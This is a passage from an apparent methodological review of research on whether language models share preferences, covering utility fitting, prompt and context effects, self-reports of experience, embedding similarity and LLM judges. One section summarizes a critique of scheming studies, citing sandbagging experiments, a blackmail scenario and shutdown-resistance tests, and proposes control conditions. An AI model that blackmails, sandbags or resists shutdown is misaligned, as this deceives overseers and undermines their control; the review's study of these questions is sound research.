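Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs whose order was still uncertain. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility (how strongly the language model favors it) and a variance (how much that utility fluctuates from choice to choice). The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is:

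P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the standardized difference into a probability. Equal averages give a probability of 50 percent, a standardized difference of 1 gives 84 percent, and a difference of 2 gives 98 percent.

If a model's choices follow one consistent order, the fitted utilities will also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit. These predictions improved as models became more capable. The largest models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. These occurred in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples, compared with the 25 percent expected from coin flips.

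To measure convergence, Mazeika and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the utilities of every pair of models. Cosine similarity is high when two lists of numbers have the same pattern. They also calculated how much each outcome's utility varied among models with similar scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. More capable models had more similar utilities by both measures. They hypothesize that overlapping training text is the cause.

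Part of the trend could come from noise. Less capable models choose less consistently, which lowers their similarity to other models even if their underlying leanings are just as close. Suppose the variance in each model's choices is 0.6 from effects common to both models, 0.1 from the model's own leanings and 0.3 from noise. The correlation between the two models is then 0.6. If the noise variance falls to 0.05, the correlation rises to 0.8, although the models have no more in common.

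Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether the utilities depended on superficial features of the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and put long passages of unrelated software text before the question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across these versions.

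These checks compare a model with itself, but they also put an upper bound on how much the prompt can contribute to agreement between models. If a model's utilities correlate at 0.9 across prompts, prompt-by-item effects and noise make up only 0.1 of the variance, so a shared prompt can add at most 0.1 to the correlation between two such models. That is good evidence that spelling, labels and minor rewording don't explain the convergence, at least if the two OpenAI models are typical. But every version forced a choice, and none made the choice part of a larger task.

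The forced-choice format allows very different rankings. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. The format therefore can't by itself explain why models without an assigned role cluster together on US policy. The results also show that one sentence assigning a role can change a ranking substantially.

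### Allowing a neutral answer

One striking result in the paper was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral option contributed to this result. Using the same 11 countries, they asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair.

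They conclude that such outputs are largely constructed in response to how researchers ask. This goes somewhat further than the result supports. A model with no leaning would choose at random or by position, and its country scores would be nearly equal, so something about the country names must have influenced GPT-4o when it had to choose. Post-training may also have taught it to call all lives equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had expected that it might deny the preference if asked outright.

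GPT-4o does not express the preference when it has a neutral option. A forced choice can make a leaning just strong enough to break a tie look like a strong preference. If several models break ties in the same way, they will appear to share a ranking that none of them would give if they could stay neutral. Khan and colleagues tested only one model and averaged its ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so their experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

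In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. The models could choose a value or answer neutrally, by saying that the two were equal or that it depended. Depending on the model, between 48.2 and 100 percent of the answers were neutral. In concrete moral dilemmas with the same options, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still picked a side, while some small Mistral models almost never did, a difference that had been hidden when the models were forced to choose.

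The neutral option also helped separate stronger preferences from weaker ones. When the researchers ranked the values using only the comparisons in which a model picked a side, the ranking better matched the model's forced choices in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. So at least some stated preferences carry over to concrete cases, and forcing models to settle the doubtful comparisons obscures this. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few decisive answers remained for a reliable ranking.

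### Choosing while writing a vlog

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, varied the task in which a model made a choice. They tested two versions of Llama, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model faced the same choices in a bare question and while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). It could write several hundred words of reasoning before choosing. The researchers collected over 1.2 million choices.

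In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Two, democracy and life expectancy, have recognized measures. The other four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. For each model, trait and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the choices differed by more than chance. They did in 37 percent of the 300 tests. The rate was also 37 percent for the larger Llama model alone, compared with 10 percent when the researchers paraphrased the prompt and 5 percent, about what chance would produce, when they changed the temperature.

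The 37 percent counts detectable differences, not their size. With 20 repetitions of every comparison in each order, even a fairly small shift can be statistically significant. The gap between the average ranks of richer "Global North" countries and "Global South" countries gives a better idea of the size. On the four matters of taste, that gap moved by an average of 1.9 places between contexts.

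Compared with its own average over the five contexts, each of the five models ranked northern countries higher when it answered the bare question and southern countries higher when it wrote a vlog script. Mistral, Qwen and Claude showed both shifts even though they favored the South overall on these traits.

This is direct evidence of a shared prompt effect. Trhlik and colleagues compared each model with itself and kept the countries and traits the same, so only the context could have caused a systematic shift. The shift raised some countries and lowered others in all five models, as a prompt-by-item effect would. Researchers who used only the bare question would have mistaken the northward shift for part of the models' own preferences.

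The evidence is good but not overwhelming. If each model were equally likely to shift either way, all five would shift together in a given context one time in 16, and the chance of this happening in at least two of five contexts would be roughly 3 percent. That calculation treats the contexts as independent, which is only approximately true, and the result concerns only the North–South gap. A shared shift also doesn't always increase agreement, because a push toward the North partly cancels any southern leaning the models already share. Trhlik and colleagues released their data, so others could check this by comparing how strongly the models' rankings correlate within the same context and across different ones.

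A vlog script may not measure the same preference as a direct question. The script is in the user's voice, so a model may choose whatever suits a vlogger, and Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes the model's preferences or its prediction of what the user expects. Either possibility is a problem for the claim that a model has one fixed ranking of countries, but not for a claim about how models answer direct questions.

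### Broad agreement and fine distinctions

Trhlik and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the utility experiment, with 50 outcomes including money, saved lives, nuclear war and changes to the AI itself. Here the broad ordering of outcomes hardly depended on the context. The rank correlation between a model's utilities in two contexts averaged 0.96.

The stability of the rankings across contexts is the best evidence for Mazeika and colleagues' convergence claim. With a correlation of 0.96, context and noise together account for only about 4% of the variance in ranks, so asking the question without context can't explain much of any agreement between models on the broad ordering. But the stability doesn't show that the models share a distinctive set of values. Almost anyone would rank a cure for Alzheimer's disease above nuclear war, and the outcomes themselves are enough to explain why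 models do too. All five contexts also required a choice between two options.

Two rankings can correlate highly overall even when many outcomes that are close together change places. On average, 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For outcomes about human life in different regions, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged 0.71. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it wrote a school essay, but it did so for none of them when asked the bare question.

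The researchers also divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest, which they describe as a shift in exchange rates. For a typical pair of contexts, the ratios differed by a factor of 1.55. Noise alone would produce some difference, and the ratios become erratic when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

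The ratios are also not the same as Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, which count how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to a life in another. Those rates come from a curve in which utility depends on the logarithm of the number of lives:

utility = a × ln(number of lives) + b

A small change in b can therefore produce a large change in the exchange rate. If a is 0.5, raising b by 0.5 divides the number of lives needed for the same utility by about 2.7. We can't tell from the factor of 2.47 how much the ten-to-one ratio would change, and Trhlik and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o. But their results are a strong reason to distrust such a precise figure when it comes from one context.

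### Preferences that do not motivate

Checking whether a preference predicts more choices of the same kind is a limited test of it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether preferences from forced choices affect how well models perform. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas: the lives of people of different religions, the lives of people from different countries, the lives of different animals, and political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944.

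The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The outcome was near the top of that model's own ranking in one version and near the bottom in the other. Three language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

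The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, with a 95 percent interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. The models could do better, since adding a direct appeal for effort produced a win rate of 76.8 percent and made a clear difference in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Promising to fund something harmful lowered the win rate to 40.5 percent against a prompt with no promise, so the models did not simply ignore the stated consequences.

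This experiment doesn't show that the preferences are unreal. Many of the low-ranked outcomes still involved saving lives, and the difference between two good causes may be a weak incentive. A model could also tend to choose one outcome over another without that tendency improving its essays. In Mazeika and colleagues' test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the preferences extend beyond forced choices, though only to other questions about what to choose.

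Zhou and Ackerman show that high predictive accuracy within one format is not enough to establish a motive. The held-out choices had the same format as the choices used to fit the utilities, so the 0.944 is closer to what Campbell and Fiske call reliability than to what they call validity. Contreras found a similar gap between how models describe themselves and how they behave. If several models share a ranking, we can reasonably expect them to make similar choices when asked the same kind of question, but not to work toward the same goals.

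### Similar descriptions of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) drew conclusions about models from similar answers to a much more unusual prompt. They told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models to begin a "self-referential feedback loop" by focusing on focus itself. They also told the models to stay with the present state, avoid "abstract, third-person explanations" and remain disciplined. After the model replied, the researchers asked what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience". A language model judged whether the answer reported a subjective experience.

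For comparison, they used prompts about the history of Rome, prompts about consciousness as a concept, and the final question on its own. In a separate experiment with the same four conditions, they asked the models to describe their current state in exactly five adjectives and measured how similar the sets of adjectives were.

| Opening prompt | Reports of experience, six models | Reports of experience, Claude 4 Opus | Average similarity of adjectives |
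|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referential | 66–100% | 100% | 0.657 |
| History of Rome | 0% | 82% | 0.628 |
| Ideas about consciousness | 0–2% | 22% | 0.587 |
| None | 0% | 100% | 0.603 |

Berg and colleagues argue that models with different training should have described such a strange situation differently. They interpret the greater similarity under the self-referential prompt as a sign of a shared "attractor state", an internal configuration that different models settle into.

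In six of the models compared, neither the final question, nor a demand for disciplined, continuous writing, nor the topic of consciousness was enough to produce reports of experience. Four paraphrases of the self-referential prompt also produced high rates of these reports, so the result doesn't depend on one exact wording.

The controls show that the opening prompt caused the reports of experience, so the agreement is a shared prompt effect. Six of the models were unanimous in reporting no experience without the prompt, but nearly all the answers reported one with it. The models agreed in both cases, so their agreement can't show which answer is closer to the truth.

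The self-referential prompt also discourages abstract explanations, but the control prompts do not. A typical denial is an explanation of this kind, beginning "As an AI language model" and then explaining what such models lack. A prompt with the same restriction but a different object of attention, such as an imagined stone, would help show whether self-reference matters.

The adjectives often repeat the prompt's wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash's example set was "Focused, Present, Recursive, Self-referential, Disciplined", and four of those words closely match words in the prompt. "Present" appears in the example sets of six of the seven models. After the prompt about Rome, which asked for "an informative text", six of the seven sets include "Informative". With no opening prompt, all seven include "Analytical". These sets were selected as illustrations, so the counts are only suggestive, but an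 attractor state seems unnecessary to explain the shared vocabulary.

The similarity figures are weaker evidence than their tiny p-values suggest. The number of pairs in each condition equals the number of all possible pairs of answers, so the averages include pairs of answers from the same model. With seven models and about 20 answers each, these make up roughly one pair in seven. They probably don't explain the whole gap between 0.657 and 0.587, because answers from the same model would then have to be about 0.5 more similar under the self-referential prompt. The tests also treat thousands of overlapping pairs as independent, and the adjective experiment used only one opening prompt per condition, without the paraphrases.

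Berg and colleagues also argue that the models were not playing a role. In Llama 3.3 70B, they adjusted internal features, or patterns of activity, associated with deception and role-play. The model claimed to be conscious in 96 percent of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16 percent when they amplified them. If the claims were a performance, one would expect suppressing the features to make them less frequent. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) replies that a model could reproduce the way people describe themselves in its training text without representing this as a performance, in which case the features would not be involved. Berg and colleagues also mention this possibility, and their data do not exclude it.

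In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) used the same opening prompt with Gemini and measured how much its answers varied when they repeated a question 30 times. On a scale where 0 means identical answers, questions about Gemini's experience scored 0.343 and philosophical questions, such as whether free will exists, scored 0.192. The greater variation counts against the idea of a stable state, although the study didn't ask the questions about experience without the opening prompt.

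*When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) allowed models to report nothing. With a deflationary prompt that included an explicit denial, several runs produced almost no observations and ended in words such as "NOTHING" or "ABSENCE". The paper takes this as a sign that models don't have to invent experiences to satisfy the prompt. It's equally possible that the models were following the prompt's suggestion, as they may have in Berg and colleagues' experiment.

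### The demand for control conditions

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see a similar problem in research on scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what people intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's unintended cues. Several horses watching the same trainer would all have given the right answer, but their agreement would not have been evidence that horses can count.

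Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of scheming have no control condition, or have one that doesn't test the claim. In one study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers instructed some models to give wrong answers and others to give right ones, so the difference in scores could simply show that models follow instructions. The critique also covers the kind of blackmail scenario described at the start, which can show that models from several companies are capable of blackmail but is poor evidence of how often they would attempt it in ordinary work.

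They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They propose testing the same structure with a harmless story. Some studies tell a model to finish a task and also to shut itself down, and treat any hesitation as resistance to being shut down. A researcher could instead tell the model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If models from every company wavered just as often over dessert, the conflict in the prompt would explain their consistency better than a shared desire to survive. If they wavered only over being shut down, that explanation would be much weaker.

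## Similarity scores, baselines and language models as judges

The dessert test works because a researcher can count which option each model picks. When models write metaphors, slogans or essays, the researcher first has to decide how alike two texts must be to count as agreement. Researchers usually use a similarity score or a language model judge to decide this, and either can make models look more alike than they are.

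### From text to a similarity score

The list of numbers in an embedding, often more than a thousand long, works like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The usual way to compare two texts is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between their arrows:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the numbers for one text, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those for the other. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher can choose a threshold, such as 0.8, and treat every pair of texts that scores above it as similar.

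The numbers capture more than a text's main idea. They also reflect its topic, language, length and register (how formal or chatty it is), and two answers to the same prompt usually have most of these in common. As a simplified picture, suppose each answer's arrow has one part that is common to all answers to the prompt and another part, at right angles to the first, for the answer's own idea. If the common part makes up a share s of the arrow's squared length, and the two ideas have a similarity of c, then:

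similarity of two answers = s + (1 − s) × c

With s at 0.7, two answers to the same prompt score 0.7 even if their ideas are unrelated (c = 0), and they score 0.8 if their ideas have a similarity of only one-third. Answers to unrelated prompts lack the common part and score close to zero. Comparing same-prompt pairs with unrelated-prompt pairs therefore shows mainly that answers depend on the prompt.

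### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended requests from WildChat, a record of real conversations with ChatGPT, and gave 100 of these to more than 70 models. The main results cover 25 of the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered every request 50 times, with sampling settings that allow a lot of variety. An OpenAI embedding model then converted the answers into numbers.

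In 79 percent of the combinations of model and request, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models. Some overlaps were word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

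The study's best-known example is the request "Write a metaphor about time". Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions to plot them, and reported that the answers formed just two clusters, a larger one centered on time as a river and a smaller one on time as a weaver. They called the overall pattern an "Artificial Hivemind" and warned that repeated exposure to such similar text could make human thinking more uniform. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, according to the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2026).

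Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with scores for pairs of answers drawn at random from the whole pool. The two answers in a random pair were nearly always to different requests. All the random pairs scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so a score of 0.8 looked extraordinary.

### A stricter baseline

Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined the evidence in September 2026, after Jiang and colleagues shared answers from 43 of the models with them. When they repeated the comparison between answers to unrelated requests, the median similarity was about 0.11. One answer in such a pair might be a blurb for an invented religion, and the other an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Two people answering the same question in English would easily score above 0.11, however original they were.

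Schaeffer and colleagues proposed comparing answers that express different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find such pairs for 50 requests, they used a clustering program to group the answers' embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. For 15 requests, the language model Claude Fable 5, which had written none of the answers, read 100 answers to each request and labeled the main idea of every answer.

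| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different labeled ideas | 0.70 | 20% |

Most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same request. Neither way of finding different ideas is perfect. The clustering program used the same embeddings that produced the similarity scores, and the labels depend on how finely a model divides ideas. If it counted "river" and "stream" as different ideas, for example, the similarity between different ideas would look too high. But the two methods are very different and gave almost the same median, which is reassuring.

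The baseline also varies widely between requests. With the clustering method, the typical similarity between different ideas ranged from 0.26 to 0.90, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 requests. Researchers who use a single threshold for every request will therefore find more "convergence" where the request leaves little room for difference. Even within one request, the scores are a weak guide to whether two answers express the same idea. If a researcher picks one pair of answers labeled with the same idea and one pair labeled with different ideas, the same-idea pair will have the higher score only about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

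The stricter baseline could be too strict. It consists entirely of models' answers, so if models share a way of writing about a topic, that style raises the baseline and hides some of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style made almost no difference across unrelated requests, where the median similarity was 0.111 for answers from the same model and 0.109 for answers from different models. They acknowledge that style could still matter within a topic.

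### What remains after the correction

Schaeffer and colleagues concede that some similarity remains after their test. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2 percent of answer pairs in one experiment scored above 0.8. That is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for answers with different ideas.

That ratio is weak evidence about agreement between models, however, because the 61.2 percent comes from answers that the same model gave to the same request. It also appears to count averages, since the chart it summarizes shows the average similarity for each model and request, whereas the rates for different ideas count individual pairs. The closest available figures for different models are the original averages of 0.71 to 0.82, which range from about the median for different ideas to only about 0.1 above it.

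Schaeffer and colleagues also collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 mostly newer models. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.81, close to the original result. The researchers also report how varied the answers were when pooled across models. One-fifteenth of the pairs in that pool come from the same model, and excluding those pairs leaves an average similarity of about 0.65 between answers from different models, well below the 0.81 for answers from the same model.

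Another measurement in the original study does compare models directly. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 1,250 answers from 25 models, found the 50 most similar to one another and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. They reasoned that if each model had a distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model.

Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the opposite extreme, in which it makes no difference which model wrote an answer. A random draw of 50 answers would then miss any particular model about 12.5 percent of the time, and so include about 22 of the 25 models. The observed count of eight is more than one, which shows that the models' answers overlap. But no one knows what the count would be for 25 writers with different ideas, so a count of eight can't show that the overlap is unusual.

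### Rivers, thieves and weavers

Because similarity scores track ideas so loosely, Schaeffer and colleagues also examined what the answers compared time to. Claude Fable 5 labeled nearly all of them from the text alone. An answer could have several labels, so the percentages in each column can add up to more than 100:

| Comparison | 15 mostly newer models, 750 answers | 43 models from the original study, 2,150 answers |
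|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

A sculptor was the second most common comparison among the newer models, at 18.4 percent. Most of the less common comparisons came from answers that offered several metaphors, and only five of the 15 models wrote such answers. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85 percent used a river and 4 percent a weaver.

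The critique argues convincingly against the two clusters. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, and the weaver was never close to being a second center. A two-dimensional plot of the original study's answers retains only about 18 percent of the variation in their embeddings, so it can easily show groups that the full data do not support.

But this correction makes the models look more alike, because using a river in 90 percent of answers shows stronger agreement than a split between two images. Schaeffer and colleagues do not dispute that one metaphor dominates, and they say they are not claiming the answers are diverse.

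The river answers also show that a similarity score can miss agreement. If a river appears in 80.5 percent of answers, two answers from different models will both contain one roughly 65 percent of the time. But the published averages imply a mean similarity of only about 0.69 between different models on this topic. A threshold of 0.8 would classify many pairs of river metaphors as different, presumably because the models describe the river in different words or at different lengths.

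Time was a favorable example for the original argument. In a labeled sample, the most common idea accounted for 68 percent of metaphors about time, the second-highest share among the 12 topics. The share was 72 percent for metaphors about change but only 23 percent for metaphors about nature. As with Parikh's trees and gemstones, near-unanimity on one subject doesn't imply near-unanimity on another.

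The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Its dominance in the models' answers could mean that models have lost variety or that they reproduce a common human habit. Jiang and colleagues collected human ratings of these answers but no answers written by people, so we can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot with online workers because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions, which is also a problem for the design of later studies.

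The missing human baseline matters most for the warning about human creativity. The counts show that many models use the same metaphor for time, but not that models are less varied than the people whose writing they might replace. Schaeffer and colleagues leave that question open.

### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the similarity depended on exact wording. They took 30 requests, had GPT-4.1 write four paraphrases of each and collected 20 answers to every version from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to the original and answers to its paraphrases.

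They concluded that the answers were fairly consistent, since the difference was only 0.04. But that difference looks larger against the stricter baseline. If different ideas already score about 0.70, answers to a single wording score only 0.12 higher, and changing the wording removes a third of that excess. This comparison is rough because the baseline comes from a different set of requests. A paraphrase also keeps the topic and the kind of text requested, so paraphrasing can't show how much of the similarity comes from those.

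Schaeffer and colleagues tried five stronger changes to the metaphor prompt. In three separate versions, they asked for a creative metaphor, one that avoids clichés, or one inspired by an unexpected field. In the fourth, they gave the model the role of a poet with startling imagery, and in the fifth, they told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else.

All five prompts increased embedding variety on most measures. With the poet prompt, the effective number of directions in which the pooled answers varied rose from 13.8 to 44.8. The effect on ideas was less clear. Among answers that Claude Fable 5 could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent under the strongest prompts, but the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20 percent to between 39 and 45 percent. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to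 about 4, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The gains also came mostly from greater variety among each model's own answers. Differences between the models' typical answers increased less, and on one of the three measures they did not clearly increase. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt can make a model rely less on its usual phrasing, but it is weak evidence that rewording makes models disagree with one another.

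The two groups also disagree about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and found that the answers were still very similar. They concluded that a general solution required changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure doesn't rule out other methods or better prompts. They add that an earlier reanalysis found no evidence that min-p increases diversity. They are right that the conclusion doesn't follow, but their own experiment doesn't show that prompts are enough, because they did not check whether the more varied answers were as good.

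### Similarity inside the models

Baselines are just as important when researchers compare models' internal activity instead of their answers. Some researchers think that models with different training develop similar internal representations because they all learn about the same world, an idea known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Researchers often measure this similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA).

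To calculate CKA, researchers run the same texts through two models and record each model's internal activations. For each model, they make a table of how similar the activations are for every pair of texts. In its usual linear form, CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It is high when both models treat the same pairs of texts as similar, even if the models differ in size.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, used CKA to compare the representations of 16 models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, everyday reasoning and common misconceptions. They found that similar representations did not mean similar answers. Pairs of models had higher CKA on problems where their answers differed (0.951) than on those where their answers matched (0.906). Average CKA was also higher on problems that at most four of 14 models solved (0.897) than on those that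 at least ten solved (0.830), although in mathematics it was higher on the easier problems.

In a separate comparison, Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 for models with random weights, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Representations of the same texts can therefore be similar even when the models have learned nothing, just as answers can be similar because they respond to the same request. Untrained networks probably preserve many of the same superficial differences between texts, such as their length or the words they contain.

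A high CKA is therefore poor evidence of shared learning unless it is compared with such a baseline. Despite the random-weights result, the trained models may still have learned something in common. Training may replace a superficial resemblance with a smaller but more meaningful one, and the total score can't distinguish between the two.

The number of texts also affects CKA, which can approach its maximum when researchers compare networks with thousands of internal values on only a few texts. This may be why the five problems that every model solved had a CKA of 0.912, against the general trend. The number of texts is less likely to explain the difference between hard and easy problems, because those groups contained similar numbers of problems (201 and 224).

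Usama and Chang also divided each network at the layer where its activity begins to indicate whether the answer will be correct. The average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode their input in similar ways but produce their output differently. We would expect this if much of the similarity comes from the input text that all the models share.

Another of their results shows how much the choice of baseline can change an interpretation. They trained a simple classifier on one model's internal activity to predict whether that model's answer would be right, then used it on other models, where it was correct 66 percent of the time. That looks fairly successful compared with the 55 percent obtained with shuffled labels, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 62.9 percent of the time, so the real advantage was only about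 three percentage points.

### One judge for every model

A language model judge avoids some of the problems with embeddings because it can recognize that two answers both describe time as a river. But if there is only one judge, its tendencies affect every model's score.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured these habits with five models that served as both test-takers and judges. Each model answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench ten times, and all five judges scored every answer from 1 to 10. For each model, the researchers divided the variance of a single score into four parts:

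| Source of variance | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
| Repeated answer | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Judge | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |

For most of the models, the judge is not the largest source of variance in a single score. But a benchmark reports an average over many questions, and averaging reduces every part of the variance except the judge's. With one answer to each of 80 questions, the other three parts for GPT-5.2 shrink from 1.274 to 0.016, while the judge's part stays at 0.339. The judge then accounts for about 96 percent of the variance in the average score. Using 800 questions would lower the total variance only from 0.355 to 0.341.

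This percentage describes uncertainty about the level of a score. It can overstate the uncertainty about rankings, because a judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't change their order. In this study, though, the order did depend on the judge. Each of three models came first under at least one judge, and Qwen tied for first when it judged itself but was last according to the panel as a whole.

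The choice of judge also affected how alike the models seemed. The five models' average scores ranged from 7.87 to 8.02 when Qwen was the judge and from 5.99 to 8.68 when Claude was. A researcher who used only Qwen could have reported that models from five companies write almost equally good answers, although Claude's scores for the same data showed a clear gap.

Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers and the differences between them cancel out. The total number of judgments stays the same. In simulations with five judgments per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best model 51 percent of the time, and rotation reduced this to 20 percent. The remaining disagreement is partly because some models had very close scores.

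### Why more questions do not help

A judge may also favor particular systems, and this affects rankings directly. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows how it limits a benchmark's reliability, which here means the share of the variance in average scores that comes from differences between systems on which the judges agree. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability can rise no higher than:

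maximum reliability = system / (system + system-by-judge)

The system term is the variance between systems' average scores across judges. The system-by-judge term is the variance due to individual judges' preferences for particular systems. Neither depends on the number of questions, so adding questions can't raise the maximum.

For MT-Bench, the paper estimates a maximum of 0.600 for a judge from a group of nine that included a deliberately weak model and an outdated one. For a judge from a group of six current ones, it estimates a maximum of 0.798, just below the conventional target of 0.8. There is always a limit, but it depends heavily on which judges a researcher would consider using.

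The formula also shows how much additional judges can help. A maximum of 0.600 means that the system-by-judge variance is two-thirds of the system variance. Averaging two judges halves the system-by-judge variance and raises the maximum to 0.75, and averaging three raises it to 0.82. These figures assume unlimited questions. The paper estimates that with only 30 questions, MT-Bench would need 25 judges from the larger group to reach 0.8.

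Changing the judges' task can help more than adding judges. When the judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the maximum for a single judge rose to 0.986. In this format, however, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Showing each pair in both orders balances this bias.

High reliability doesn't mean that the judges are right, because the formula counts any preference they share as a real difference between systems. If every judge favored long answers, systems that wrote long answers would score well with all of them, and the estimated reliability would increase.

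### Habits that a whole panel has in common

A panel of judges removes only the biases that its members don't share, so using different model families should help somewhat. In a test with five open-weight judges, *Ask Which, Not How Good* found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, after adjusting for how they used the scale. A panel from one family therefore provides fewer independent opinions than its size suggests.

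Some tendencies are common to many model families, however. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) studied how evaluators score the same content in 23 languages, using English instructions and answers and professional human translations of them. Four of the evaluators were language models that followed a written scoring guide. The other four were reward models, which developers train to score answers and often use to train other models. The evaluators were built on several model families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

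Nearly all of the judges gave some of their highest scores to Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and some of their lowest to English, French, Italian and Spanish. Among the prompted judges, the average difference between the most and least favored languages was 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Two other judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed a similar pattern, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points. Languages with less text on the web tended to receive higher scores.

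The evaluators did not agree on the full order of the languages. Correlations between their average scores for the 23 languages were moderate within some evaluator families and close to zero for some pairs of evaluators from different families. Averaging all eight evaluators' scores would therefore remove many of their differences over mid-ranked languages, but the result would still tend to favor Hindi over English.

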